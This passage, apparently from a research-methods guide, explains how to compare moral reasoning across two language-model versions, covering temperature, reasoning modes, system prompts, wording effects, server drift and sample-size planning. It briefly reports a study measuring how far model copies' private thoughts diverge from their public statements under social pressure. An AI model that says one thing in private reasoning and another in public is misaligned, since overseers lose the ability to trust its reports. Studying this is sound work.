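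These figures describe actions in one scenario, so they don't show how much temperature changes the reasons a model gives. Costa and colleagues used a broader test, a questionnaire in which models played 100 different characters and rated 30 moral questions from 0 to 5. For five OpenAI models, they took the probabilities of the six possible ratings from each model's output and used the softmax formula to calculate the results at other temperatures. As a check, they drew 50 samples per question from the smallest models at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and these agreed well with the calculated results.

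The ratings for a given character became much less steady as the temperature rose. The effect of changing the character, which is closer to a comparison between two versions, varied more moderately. The method yields a whole temperature curve from one query, but it works only when the first token contains the answer, which is rarely the case in a written justification.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, came closer to studying reasons. They asked 14 models to play a teacher, respond to 88 workplace dilemmas and explain their decisions. Nine experts assigned each answer to one of three stages of moral development. The stage scores changed little across five temperatures from 0 to 1. The rate of harmful responses to prompts that asked for a bad teacher was less stable. It fell at higher temperatures in some models and rose and fell erratically in a few. The stability of the stage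 scores is only mildly reassuring for a study of frameworks, because an answer could switch from a consequentialist reason to a deontological one and stay in the same stage.

A study can also find little variation because it collected too little data. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured the model's internal activity on 17 moral prompts at six temperatures from 0 to 0.5. Their summary measures stayed in similar ranges across temperatures. But they had only one answer per prompt at each temperature, and they say that these data cannot establish that temperature makes no difference.

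### What a single run at temperature 0 leaves out

Some studies treat answers at temperature 0 as exactly repeatable and collect one per prompt. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, did this with 847 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. They presented the dilemmas in English and Chinese, told nine models which language to reason in, and counted how often the verdict changed between conditions. For Claude Sonnet 4, this flip rate was 17.7 percent (95 percent interval, 16.0 to 19.5).

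Li and colleagues calculated the interval with a *bootstrap*. They drew 10,000 new datasets of the same size from the existing one, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result for each. The interval covers uncertainty from the choice of stories, because its width is what resampling about 1,900 stories would give and their discussion of borderline models refers to "different story samples". Li and colleagues write that "random-seed variation does not apply" at temperature 0, but the results of Libert and colleagues show that hosted models can still vary at that setting.

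This matters more for a flip rate than for an average. Random errors in individual verdicts partly cancel in an average, but a flip rate counts changes in both directions, so noise tends to raise it. Suppose each verdict has a 5 percent chance of flipping on any given run. Two runs of the same condition would then disagree on 9.5 percent of stories, and the bootstrap would put a narrow interval around that figure. Running one unchanged condition a second time would have shown how much of the 17.7 percent was this kind of noise.

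### When two versions offer different controls

Some recent models, particularly those that reason before they answer, accept no temperature setting. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) requested temperature 0 where they controlled the setting in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, but they sent no temperature to GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini, which ran at the provider's default. Because the available controls can change between versions, the researcher should check the current documentation for both versions and test whether the server applies the setting, ignores it or returns an error. Libert and colleagues list GPT-5 among the models they sampled at eleven temperatures, but GPT-5 never made the illegal trade, so their results cannot show whether the setting had any effect.

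If New's temperature cannot be set, setting Old's to 0 would be a mistake. Suppose New's default temperature is 1 and both versions favour a consequentialist reason by the same logit gap of 0.1. Old would then have a consequentialist share of 100 percent and New 52.5 percent, solely because their temperatures differ. It is better to run both at their defaults and then vary Old's temperature separately to see how much its share changes.

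Even when both versions accept the same temperature setting, they may not be equally random. If training doubled all of New's logits, New at temperature 1 would behave like Old at 0.5. For example, if the logits of two reasons differed by 0.5 in Old, they would differ by 1.0 in New. At temperature 1, the preferred reason's share would rise from 62 to 73 percent, although both versions preferred the same reason. Costa and colleagues ran their main test at temperature 0.1 for every model, but the typical spread of repeated ratings was about 0.3 points in the least steady models and about 0.01 in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

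The main comparison should keep the settings people use and report how much each version's answers vary within a prompt, so that readers can see whether New has become more consistent as well as whether its average has moved. Adjusting New's temperature until its answers vary as much as Old's would remove the rise in the share from 62 to 73 percent, which someone who uses both versions at temperature 1 will see. *Top-p*, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens before the draw, needs the same care. Libert and colleagues fixed it at 1.0, which excludes none.

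### Matching the reasoning mode

Many models can write out a long chain of reasoning before the final answer. Users can often turn this reasoning on or off, or limit its length by setting a *reasoning budget*. Samway and colleagues found that the same models gave more consequentialist reasons when they decided first and explained afterwards, which suggests that this setting could affect a framework share.

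Jiang and colleagues compared one model, Qwen3-235B, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, its average stage score rose from 2.68 to 2.81 on a scale from 1 to 3, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 68 to 89 percent. The increase in harmful responses is more convincing, although two-thirds of it came from one of four categories, inappropriate requests from students, where the rate rose from 0 to 56 percent. The rise in the stage score is small for a test of 88 dilemmas. The published tables also show identical English and Chinese scores for the model on all five kinds of dilemma with reasoning off, so one row may be a copy of the other.

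Suppose Old has a consequentialist share of 50 percent with reasoning off and 58 percent with it on, and New has 51 and 59 percent. Comparing Old with reasoning off to New with it on would show a 9-point rise, of which 8 points come from the reasoning mode. The researcher can avoid this by using the same mode for both versions. A *crossed* design, which runs each version in both modes, needs twice as many responses but also shows whether the difference between the versions depends on the mode.

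Matching is harder when the versions offer different modes. If Old cannot reason at length, New with reasoning off is the closest match. Testing New at its default setting is a separate comparison, which shows what users now receive. If New cannot turn reasoning off, researchers can compare the two products but cannot separate the effect of reasoning from other changes.

"High" effort may mean 2,000 tokens of reasoning in one version and 10,000 in the next, so the researcher should record how many tokens each version used and check whether either reached its limit. If the prompt specifies a reasoning language, it should be the same for both versions. Li and colleagues found that changing the reasoning language shifted the rate of harsh verdicts by 7.2 points on average, about twice the effect of changing the language of the story.

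### Choosing the settings

If a claim is about what users experience, the main comparison should run each version at the settings people actually use. For an application, these are the temperature, top-p and reasoning mode its developer chose. For direct use through a provider's API, the defaults are usually the best guide. If the defaults changed between Old and New, the researcher can also run New under Old's settings, where New allows it, to see how much of the difference comes from the settings. If a claim is about each version's preferred answer, temperature 0 is a reasonable main setting, with a few repeats per prompt to measure the remaining variation.

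The researcher should choose the main setting before seeing the results, then repeat part of the study at a few others as a sensitivity check. In the invented comparison, where the main run uses temperature 1, the researcher could take one scenario from each of the 40 topics and collect ten samples from each version at temperatures 0 and 0.5. That adds 1,600 answers to the original 4,000. At temperature 0.5, the difference between Old and New would have a standard error of up to 3.5 points from sampling noise, so the check could detect a reversal or a very large change but not a shift of 2 or 3 points. If New's share is higher at temperature 1 and lower at 0, the researcher should report both results and limit the claim about users to the setting those users have.

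## Holding the system prompt, wording and collection date equal

A *system prompt* is text that a product's operator places ahead of the user's message, often without showing it to the user. It may give the model a name, set its tone or tell it how to handle sensitive subjects. A chat app's user is talking to a model version combined with a system prompt. The operator can change either one without changing the other, so a change in the product does not always mean that the model has changed.

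### Separating the model from the product

Suppose a company launches New with a rewritten system prompt. A researcher who has both versions and both system prompts can run all four combinations. These consequentialist shares are invented.

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt | Effect of the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 58% | +8 points |
| New model | 52% | 61% | +9 points |
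| Effect of the model | +2 points | +3 points | |

The product's share rose by 11 points, from 50 to 61 percent. If we switch the model first and the system prompt second, the model accounts for 2 points and the system prompt for 9. In the other order, the model accounts for 3 points and the system prompt for 8. Neither order is more correct, so the researcher can report both or the averages, which are 2.5 points for the model and 8.5 for the system prompt. In both orders, most of the change that a user might attribute to the new model comes from the system prompt.

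The model's effect is one point larger under the new system prompt than under the old one. Statisticians call this difference between differences, (61 − 58) − (52 − 50) = 1, an *interaction*. With 2,000 answers for each combination, the standard error is up to 1.6 points for each estimate of the model's effect and up to 2.2 points for the interaction, so an interaction of 1 point could easily be sampling noise. Averaging the two model effects uses all 8,000 answers and lowers the standard error to at most 1.1 points, so the larger design also measures the model's effect more precisely.

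A large interaction would make that average misleading. Suppose the new system prompt tells the model to consider everyone affected, and New follows such instructions more closely than Old. Old's share might rise from 50 to 52 percent and New's from 50 to 62. The versions would have equal shares under one system prompt and differ by 10 points under the other, so an average effect of 5 points would describe neither.

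Researchers outside the company may not have its system prompts. Without them, they can compare the products through the app, or the models through the API with their own system prompt, but they cannot divide the 11 points between the two causes.

### Why an empty system prompt is also a condition

Many researchers send no system prompt. This treats both versions equally, but it only shows how they behave without instructions, which may differ from how they behave in a product. If model version and system prompt interact, two versions can match without a system prompt and differ with the one users get.

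A request may also contain a system prompt when the researcher thinks it has none. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* examined what command-line tools for programmers send along with a question. By default, Anthropic's tool added a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering to each moral dilemma and gave the model 30 tools to call. With every optional feature switched off, it still added about 500 characters. The proportion of answers in a readable format differed by 41 percentage points between such tools and direct API calls for Claude Haiku 4.5, but by 0.2 points or less for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two sets of answers came from different periods, so the gap may not be entirely due to the tools. Direct API calls avoid the problem, and saving each full request lets others check what the model received.

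### How far instructions move moral answers

Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench tests models on 100 ethically difficult everyday situations, such as a doctor who wants to bypass protocol to enrol a minor in a cancer study. Three judge models decide by majority vote whether each response leans consequentialist or deontological. According to The Decoder's news report *Same prompt, different morals*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most when the system prompt told it to favour one framework. Across all model families, deontological instructions had a stronger effect than consequentialist ones.

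The Decoder reports the direction of these shifts but not their size. Still, if models respond unequally to the same system prompt, an interaction between system prompt and version is a realistic possibility. Gemini also refused more often under both kinds of instruction, and a change in refusals can shift the share of the remaining answers that use each moral framework.

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) measured the effect of a similar manipulation by adding ten moral framings to its dilemmas and recording how often models chose the utilitarian option. The average was 82 percent with a one-sentence utilitarian slogan, 80 percent with a set of rules about virtue, 63 percent with a deontological framing, and below 45 percent with framings about family or law. The answer conflicted with the explanation in 14 percent of cases under the deontological framing, compared with less than 6 percent under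 the utilitarian and virtue framings. An instruction can therefore change a model's stated reasons without a matching change in its verdicts.

These instructions explicitly named a moral outlook, which an ordinary product's system prompt rarely does. In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Fukui (2026) tested subtler ones on four models in Japanese and English. The system prompt contained either no ethical instruction, a short list of rules, the same rules with reasons, or a text that made ethical reflection part of the model's identity. In each of more than 600 simulations, ten copies of a model talked for 16 turns while an automated facilitator put them under growing social pressure. The main outcome was an index of how far the copies' private thoughts diverged from their public statements, based on keyword counts and the amount of private writing.

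Fukui ran 24 tests of whether the instructions changed this index. Only three remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, all for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in Japanese. Those three are weak evidence, because Fukui took the Llama data from the earlier study whose results had suggested the hypotheses. None of the 18 tests on the three newly run models remained significant.

Fukui's main conclusion is that the form of the instruction matters in models that deliberate at length, and it rests largely on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Japanese, the model's index was about 1.5 points higher with reasoned rules than with the identity text, and in English it was 1.4 points higher. Each gap is about two standard errors, with 15 simulations per condition. The agreement between languages is encouraging, but this was the widest gap among several possible comparisons, and the index does not measure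 which moral reasons a model gives. Even the condition without ethical instructions included a fixed set of alignment instructions, which every copy received.

Blunt instructions can therefore change moral answers substantially, but the effect of subtler ones is uncertain. To learn how a company's rewritten system prompt affected the framework share, a researcher has to measure the share under both versions of the prompt.

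### A shared wording can still mislead

The prompt, including the instructions about how to answer, also has to be the same for both versions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models assigned blame differently when the story's point of view changed or when they were asked for the verdict before the explanation instead of after it. They recommend treating such choices as experimental factors. Even when every model gets identical text, the result of the comparison can depend on that text.

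*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeats a study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl. They had reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before answering, was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, which does not. In one prompt, they named the trolley problem without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a yes or no and the number of deaths. They did the same for the footbridge case in a second prompt.

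Himmelreich sent each prompt 1,000 times to GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini. He used the API's default settings and no system prompt. As in the original comparison, the reasoning models said yes more often than GPT-4o in both cases. But GPT-4o-mini, which also answers without reasoning first, said yes to pulling the lever 99 percent of the time.

He then tried four wordings, with 100 answers per model for each: the original, one with "Yes or No" reversed to "No or Yes", one with a full description of the problem in place of its name, and one asking whether it was "morally permissible" to pull the lever. The table shows yes answers to pulling the lever as a percentage of all responses.

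| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| Reversed options | 14 | 88 | 94 | 100 |
| Full description | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| "Morally permissible" | 99 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

GPT-4o appears far less utilitarian than the others with the original wording, but the gap almost disappears with either of the last two wordings. Most of its low score came from missing answers. With the original wording, it refused in 21 percent of its responses, discussed the problem without a clear answer in 48 percent, and said no in only 17 percent. It said yes in the other 14 percent. Excluding the refusals and unclear answers would not have fixed the comparison, because yes would still have made up only 45 percent of the remaining responses.

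Himmelreich attributes the refusals to "Should I", which asks the model for advice and may trigger its safety training. This can explain only part of the result, because GPT-4o still said yes every time when the full description replaced the opening sentence and the "Should I" question stayed. The low score seems to have required both the request for advice and the missing description.

The last wording also changes the question, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. Many deontologists permit diverting the trolley, so a yes rate of 99 percent is weak evidence of a utilitarian outlook. The answers include no reasons that could show whether the outlook is utilitarian.

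In the footbridge case, changing the wording reversed which of two models more often answered yes to pushing the person. When the prompt described the scene, o3 answered yes in 43 percent of responses and GPT-4o-mini in none. When the question was about permissibility, o3 answered yes in 9 percent and GPT-4o-mini in 92 percent. If these were two versions of one model, a researcher would report a 43-point rise from GPT-4o-mini to o3 with the first wording and an 83-point fall with the second.

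GPT-4o-mini may have been responding partly to the word "yes". In the trolley case, it said yes even when the wording swapped the meanings of yes and no. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* separated several such effects by asking models whether they approved or opposed an action and varying which option came first. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards whichever option came last. Showing each order equally often cancels the position effect, but the word bias remains unless the researcher also reverses the question.

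Researchers studying justifications can avoid most of this by letting the model answer in its own words. When the same study did so, two judge models from different developers both found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of 23,035 responses. If the design needs a fixed choice, researchers should show each order in half of the samples for every prompt and version.

The invented comparison has only one wording per scenario, so its result applies only to those wordings. The researcher could write a second wording for one scenario in each topic and collect ten answers to it from each model version, to look for a reversal like the one in the footbridge case. Like the temperature check, these 800 extra answers could reveal a reversal of that size but not a small shift.

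### The same version on a different date

Himmelreich collected his main data on 5 March 2026 and tested the four wordings on 14 March. GPT-4o's yes rate for the original trolley prompt was 30.3 percent in the first run and 14 percent in the second. Both runs used the same snapshot and prompt with default settings, and the API returned the same model name each time.

Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap. If the true rate had stayed the same and the answers were independent, a gap this large between runs of 1,000 and 100 would occur less than one time in a thousand. Himmelreich also reports that the rates were stable within each session, which suggests that something changed between the two dates.

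Himmelreich thinks OpenAI may have changed a safety filter outside the model. That would fit the refusal rate, which rose from 1.7 percent in the original study to 13.7 percent on 5 March and 21 percent on 14 March, all with the same snapshot. But he cannot rule out other changes to the servers. He did not record *system_fingerprint*, a code that OpenAI's API returns to identify the set-up behind each response. A change in this code would have supported his explanation but not shown which part of the set-up mattered.

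*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found a similar problem with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its documentation, Anthropic describes the model's identifier as a fixed snapshot, but says that the surrounding system, including its safety classifiers and sampling software, can change and cause "minor differences". Between June and August 2026, the effect of option order on the model's answers shrank from −0.176 to −0.091 with reasoning off. This estimate uses only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons found a similar reduction. A measure of how much the answers depended on whether the question asked about approval or opposition stayed at −0.273, so a researcher tracking only that measure would have missed the change.

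The reasoning mode changed more. At the low setting, the model reasoned before 59 percent of its answers in June and before none in August, although the request was the same. The model also began giving refusals on two dilemmas about veterinary care. The study could not identify the cause of any of these changes.

Other models were steadier. The study sent identical prompts again after a few days or weeks and compared the answers.

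| Model | Time between runs | Identical answers | Change in average stance (scale −1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 weeks | 97.5% | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 weeks | 98.8% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% | +0.001 |

GPT-5.6 Luna changed about one answer in seven, but its average stance hardly moved. Sampling noise can explain this. If a model gives its preferred answer 92 percent of the time and the other answer 8 percent of the time, two runs of the same question will match about 85 percent of the time (0.92² + 0.08²) and differ about one time in seven. Drift is therefore easier to detect in a version's average stance than in the number of answers that change.

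### Collecting the answers

Drift is most misleading when a researcher compares New's answers with Old's stored ones. Suppose Old had a consequentialist share of 50 percent in March and New has 56 percent in September. If a server change over the summer added 4 points to both versions, Old would now score 54 percent, and only 2 of the 6 points would be due to the new version. The researcher can avoid this error by collecting Old's answers again alongside New's, and can measure how far Old has drifted by comparing its fresh answers with the stored ones.

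This works only while the provider still offers Old. OpenAI had already retired o1-mini when Himmelreich repeated the study, so he used o3-mini, the closest successor. The best time to run both versions is soon after New's release. If Old is no longer available, comparing a third version's answers from both dates can give a rough idea of the drift, but other models may have drifted more or less than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

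Before collecting data, the researcher should choose model names that refer to fixed snapshots, because a general name may point to a newer model later. The provider's documentation lists which names are fixed. A name without a date can be fixed, as is the case for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researcher should also specify the settings in each request, including those that match the defaults, so that a change in the defaults cannot affect the results unnoticed.

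The researcher should then mix the requests for Old and New and send them in random order. If all of Old's answers were collected on Monday and all of New's on Thursday, a server change on Wednesday would look like a difference between the versions. With the requests mixed, a change that affects both versions equally cancels out when they are compared. Requests with different wordings or system prompts should be mixed for the same reason. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* collected its data one question form at a time, so it could not separate the effects of form and date within a model, and it advises later studies to mix the forms.

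Collecting samples over several days limits the effect of any one unusual day. In the invented comparison, the researcher could collect two of the ten samples for each prompt and version on each of five days, for a total of 800 requests a day, freshly shuffled each day. Sampling noise would give the difference between Old and New on a single day a standard error of up to 3.5 points. The highest and lowest of the five daily differences would typically be about 8 points apart even if nothing had changed between days, so a spread of that size is no cause for concern.

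For every response, the researcher should save the time, the model name returned by the API, the number of reasoning tokens and, if the provider supplies one, the backend identifier. If the identifier changes on the third day, the researcher can use these records to compare each version's results before and after the change. The comparison between Old and New remains valid if both versions' results change by the same amount. If only one version's results change, the difference between Old and New depends on the collection date, so the researcher should report the results by date.

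## Choosing how many scenarios and how many samples per prompt

The invented comparison has 200 scenarios and ten samples per prompt from each version, which makes 4,000 answers. The same total would cover 400 scenarios with five samples each, or 2,000 scenarios with one. These designs can detect shifts of very different sizes, because extra samples per prompt reduce only one of the two sources of error.

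### Two sources of error

The true difference between the versions on a scenario is New's true consequentialist share minus Old's. This difference can vary across scenarios. For example, New might be 20 points higher on a scenario about a white lie and 5 points lower on one about perjury. The *between-scenario variance*, *ω*², is the variance of this true difference across scenarios.

The researcher observes only *K* samples from each version. If a version's true share on a scenario is *x*, a single yes-or-no answer has a variance of *x*(1 − *x*), and the average of *K* answers has a variance of *x*(1 − *x*)/*K*. Let *σ*²(Old) and *σ*²(New) be the averages of *x*(1 − *x*) over the scenarios for each version. The two versions' answers are separate random draws, so their variances add. The observed difference on a randomly chosen scenario therefore has a variance of *ω*² + (*σ*²(Old) + *σ*²(New))/*K*,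 and averaging over *n* independent scenarios divides this by *n*:

variance of the average difference = ( *ω*² + (*σ*²(Old) + *σ*²(New)) / *K* ) / *n*

Miller uses this decomposition to plan comparisons of two models on the same questions. Subtracting one version's score from the other's on each scenario removes the variation they share. If New scores exactly 5 points higher than Old on every scenario, *ω*² is zero, however much scores vary between scenarios.

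Increasing *K*, the number of samples per prompt, reduces only the sampling noise, so the variance never falls below *ω*²/*n*. Quadrupling the number of scenarios, *n*, halves the standard error whatever the value of *K*. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* is an extreme case, with 1.35 million calls to models but at most 18 dilemmas behind each of its main estimates. It calculates its intervals from the dilemmas, on the grounds that the calls "buy stable cell estimates, not degrees of freedom".

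### The smallest shift a design can find

The *minimum detectable shift* is the smallest true difference that a design would find with a stated probability, here 80 percent. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a result is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true shift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, random error would push the estimate below the threshold half the time. To clear it 80 percent of the time, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8 in total. Rearranging gives Miller's formula for the number of scenarios needed to detect a shift of *δ*:

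*n* = 2.8² × ( *ω*² + (*σ*²(Old) + *σ*²(New)) / *K* ) / *δ*²

For the invented comparison, suppose each version's true shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across scenarios. The variance of the shares is then 1/12, and the average of *x*(1 − *x*) is 1/6. If the two versions' shares also have a correlation of 0.5, *ω*² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12. Miller gives 1/9 for the same conditions, but that would require a correlation of 1/3. Because of this error, he calculates that detecting a 3-point difference without sampling noise takes 969 questions, when it takes 727.

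The table gives the minimum detectable shift for 200 scenarios. The last column leaves out *ω*², which is appropriate if the claim concerns only those scenarios.

| Samples per prompt from each version | Shift detectable for scenarios in general (invented) | Shift detectable for these 200 scenarios only (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 points | 11.4 points |
| 2 | 9.9 points | 8.1 points |
| 5 | 7.7 points | 5.1 points |
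| 10 | 6.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 6.3 points | 2.6 points |
| No limit | 5.7 points | 0 |

For the general claim, going from one sample per prompt to five lowers the detectable shift by 5.1 points. Going from 10 to 20 lowers it by half a point and requires another 4,000 answers. Using those answers for 200 new scenarios instead, with 10 samples each, would lower the detectable shift to 4.8 points. These figures assume the scenarios are independent. If scenarios on the same topic tend to shift together, the detectable shift for scenarios in general is larger.

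A design that is too small also exaggerates the differences it detects. With ten samples per prompt, the standard error for scenarios in general is 2.4 points, so only differences of more than 4.7 points are significant. If the true shift is 3 points, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it by more than half.

### How the claim changes the numbers

The same 4,000 answers support a claim about all 200 scenarios much better than a claim about one topic. For a topic with five scenarios and ten samples per prompt, the smallest detectable shift is about 23 points, and that applies only to those five scenarios. Detecting a 10-point shift on them takes about 53 samples per prompt from each version.

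For the topic in general, the smallest detectable shift is 43 points, and even unlimited samples per prompt would not bring it below 36. The true minimum is higher, because the 2.8 rule assumes the variances are known. Estimating the spread from only five differences requires a wider margin, which raises the minimum from 43 points to about 57. Testing all 40 topics raises it further, because it requires a stricter threshold than 5 percent. Detecting a 10-point shift in one topic with ten samples per prompt would take about 92 scenarios.

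A claim about a single prompt involves no between-scenario variance, so only the number of samples matters. Telling a true share of 50 percent from one of 70 percent takes about 93 samples from each version. The 2.8 rule gives about 90, slightly fewer than the usual formula for two proportions, which sets the threshold using the pooled share of 60 percent, where the noise is a little greater. With ten samples from each version, the researcher would detect this change only about one time in eight. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library with a power calculation for two proportions and a simulation for cases where the same questions tend to be hard for both models.

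Some published intervals reflect only how much results vary when the same tasks are repeated, when readers probably want to know how the models would compare on other tasks too. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 computer tasks, bases its error bars on repeated runs of those tasks. Messing found that these intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but that the intervals overlapped in all 16 pairs when he allowed for the choice of tasks and for the software that runs each agent.

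### How large the two noises are in practice

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on many tests with right and wrong answers. It distinguishes prediction noise (sampling noise) from data noise (the effect of which questions the test contains). When the models were compared on the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. This means that the combined sampling variance of the two models was typically more than four times *ω*². The invented comparison uses a ratio of exactly four, which is in a realistic range, at least for mathematics.

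The ratio can be much higher when two models are closely related. Wang also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, to follow two training runs that started from the same model checkpoint. The standard error from prediction noise was about six times that from data noise, so the variance ratio was about 36. Reducing the prediction noise to the level of the data noise would take about 36 answers per task. If Old and New are similar in the same way, *ω*² could be far below 1/12. For example, with a correlation of 0.9 between their true shares, it would be 1/60, and the invented design could detect a shift of 4.4 points instead of 6.8.

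The balance also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. This fits Miller's advice against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

Messing (2026) found that on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, differences between questions caused most of the error, and variation between repeated calls added little. This seems to conflict with Wang's results, but Messing was estimating the accuracy of individual models, which depends on how hard the questions are. Much of the variation in difficulty cancels when two models answer the same questions, as they did in Wang's measurements. Messing's breakdown also describes a design with eight repeats, which had already averaged away most of the repeat noise.

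Neither set of measurements concerns moral reasons, but Madur's counts of how often a model named different frameworks in three draws give a rough idea of the sampling noise. If a label appears with probability *x*, the probability that it appears in some but not all of three draws is 3*x*(1 − *x*), which is three times the sampling variance. Madur found disagreement on 4 to 22 percent of scenarios, so the average sampling variance of any one framework label was at most about 0.01 to 0.07, well below the 1/6 assumed here. The invented figures therefore probably overstate the sampling noise, and if the versions are close relatives, they overstate *ω*² as well. Either could be overstated by more than the other, so the ratio between them has to come from a pilot.

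### Dividing a budget between scenarios and samples

If new scenarios cost nothing, the researcher should take one sample per prompt and use as many scenarios as possible. The sampling noise in the average depends only on the total number of answers, *n* × *K*, so spreading a fixed total over more scenarios leaves that noise unchanged and reduces the error from differences between scenarios. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for ordinary call noise when items are drawn from a fixed benchmark, although its measure contains a further noise term that repeats do reduce. In the invented comparison, a design with 2,000 scenarios and one sample from each version could detect a 4.0-point shift, compared with 6.8 points for 200 scenarios and ten samples from each.

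Good scenarios are expensive, though, because someone has to write and check them. Let *c* be the cost of a scenario and *p* the cost of a pair of samples, one from each version, including the labelling. The total cost is *n*(*c* + *Kp*). For a fixed budget, the variance of the average difference is then proportional to

( *ω*² + (*σ*²(Old) + *σ*²(New)) / *K* ) × ( *c* + *Kp* )

Multiplying this out gives four terms. Two do not involve *K*. Of the others, *ω*²*pK* rises with *K* and (*σ*²(Old) + *σ*²(New))*c*/*K* falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at

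*K* = √( (*σ*²(Old) + *σ*²(New)) / *ω*² × *c* / *p* )

With the invented variances, the first ratio is 4. If a scenario costs ten times as much as a pair of samples, *K* is √40, or about 6. If it costs 100 times as much, *K* is 20.

The researcher doesn't need to hit this number exactly. At a cost ratio of ten, taking four or ten samples per prompt would cost only about 5 percent more than the best choice for the same precision, while taking one would roughly double the cost. The invented design is already close to the best one. Spending its budget on 250 scenarios with six samples each would lower the detectable shift only from 6.8 to 6.6 points.

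The rule applies when the researcher can add scenarios and wants to generalise beyond those tested. If the claim is only about a fixed list of scenarios, or if no other suitable scenarios exist, the rest of the budget should go into more samples or new wordings.

#### Giving some scenarios more samples than others

A version needs few samples on a scenario where it always gives the same reason, and many where its reasons are evenly split. In theory, the best plan is Neyman allocation, which makes the number of samples proportional to the standard deviation of a single answer. But *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work by Cai and Rafi showing that noisy estimates from a small pilot can make such a plan less efficient than an equal split. For example, if a version gives one reason 80 percent of the time, a pilot of five samples will produce identical labels about a third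 of the time, and the estimated standard deviation will then be zero.

The possible gain from varying the number of samples per prompt is also small for yes-or-no labels. If the true shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the best allocation reduces the variance due to sampling noise by about 7 percent and leaves *ω*² unchanged. Using the same number of samples for every prompt is simpler and nearly as good.

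More elaborate methods may do better in other kinds of evaluation. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a fixed budget between testing more tasks and repeating selected ones. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6 percent at the same budget of 1,100 outputs. It is unclear whether moral justifications would allow a similar gain, since programming tasks have checkable answers and a different pattern of noise.

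#### Scenarios or wordings

A second wording of a scenario reduces the part of the error that comes from phrasing. A new scenario does this too, because it has its own wording, and it also adds a new moral case. Suppose that a quarter of the invented *ω*² of 1/12 comes from wording. Splitting each scenario's ten samples between two wordings would lower the detectable shift from 6.8 to 6.5 points. Using the same number of answers for 400 scenarios, with one wording and five samples each, would lower it to 5.4. Second wordings are worthwhile when they are much easier to produce than new scenarios, or when there are no more scenarios to add.

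Adding scenarios does not average out the effect of an instruction that every prompt shares. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved identical instructions from the user's message to the system prompt and found that 22.5 percent of verdicts changed, against a noise floor of 8.3 percent. These are changes within each model, and they cancel in a comparison of two versions if they affect both equally. But suppose the difference between Old and New varies across reasonable instructions with a standard deviation of 3 points. With a single instruction, the detectable shift for a claim covering all such instructions is about 10.8 points, and no number of scenarios could bring it below 8.4. Dividing the same number of answers among three instructions would lower the detectable shift from 10.8 to about 8.3.

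Messing tested this kind of trade-off on MMLU, using a fixed budget of calls to estimate each model's accuracy. One strategy was to ask every question three times. Another was to ask as many different questions as possible, once each and in one wording. A third was to run a pilot of 30 questions and use the results to decide what to add, which was the other 170 available questions first and then new wordings. Repeating every question gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of the pilot-guided strategy. The second strategy stopped improving once the questions ran out, and at larger budgets its error was about twice that of the pilot-guided strategy.

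### Estimating the variances from a pilot

A pilot needs at least two samples per prompt from each version, because with only one the researcher cannot separate sampling noise from a real difference. It should use the same settings and judge as the main study. Miller also advises drawing whole clusters, so that the researcher can see how much scenarios in the same topic resemble each other. For the invented comparison, the researcher might take eight of the 40 topics, with all five scenarios in each, and collect five samples per prompt from both versions, for a total of 400 answers.

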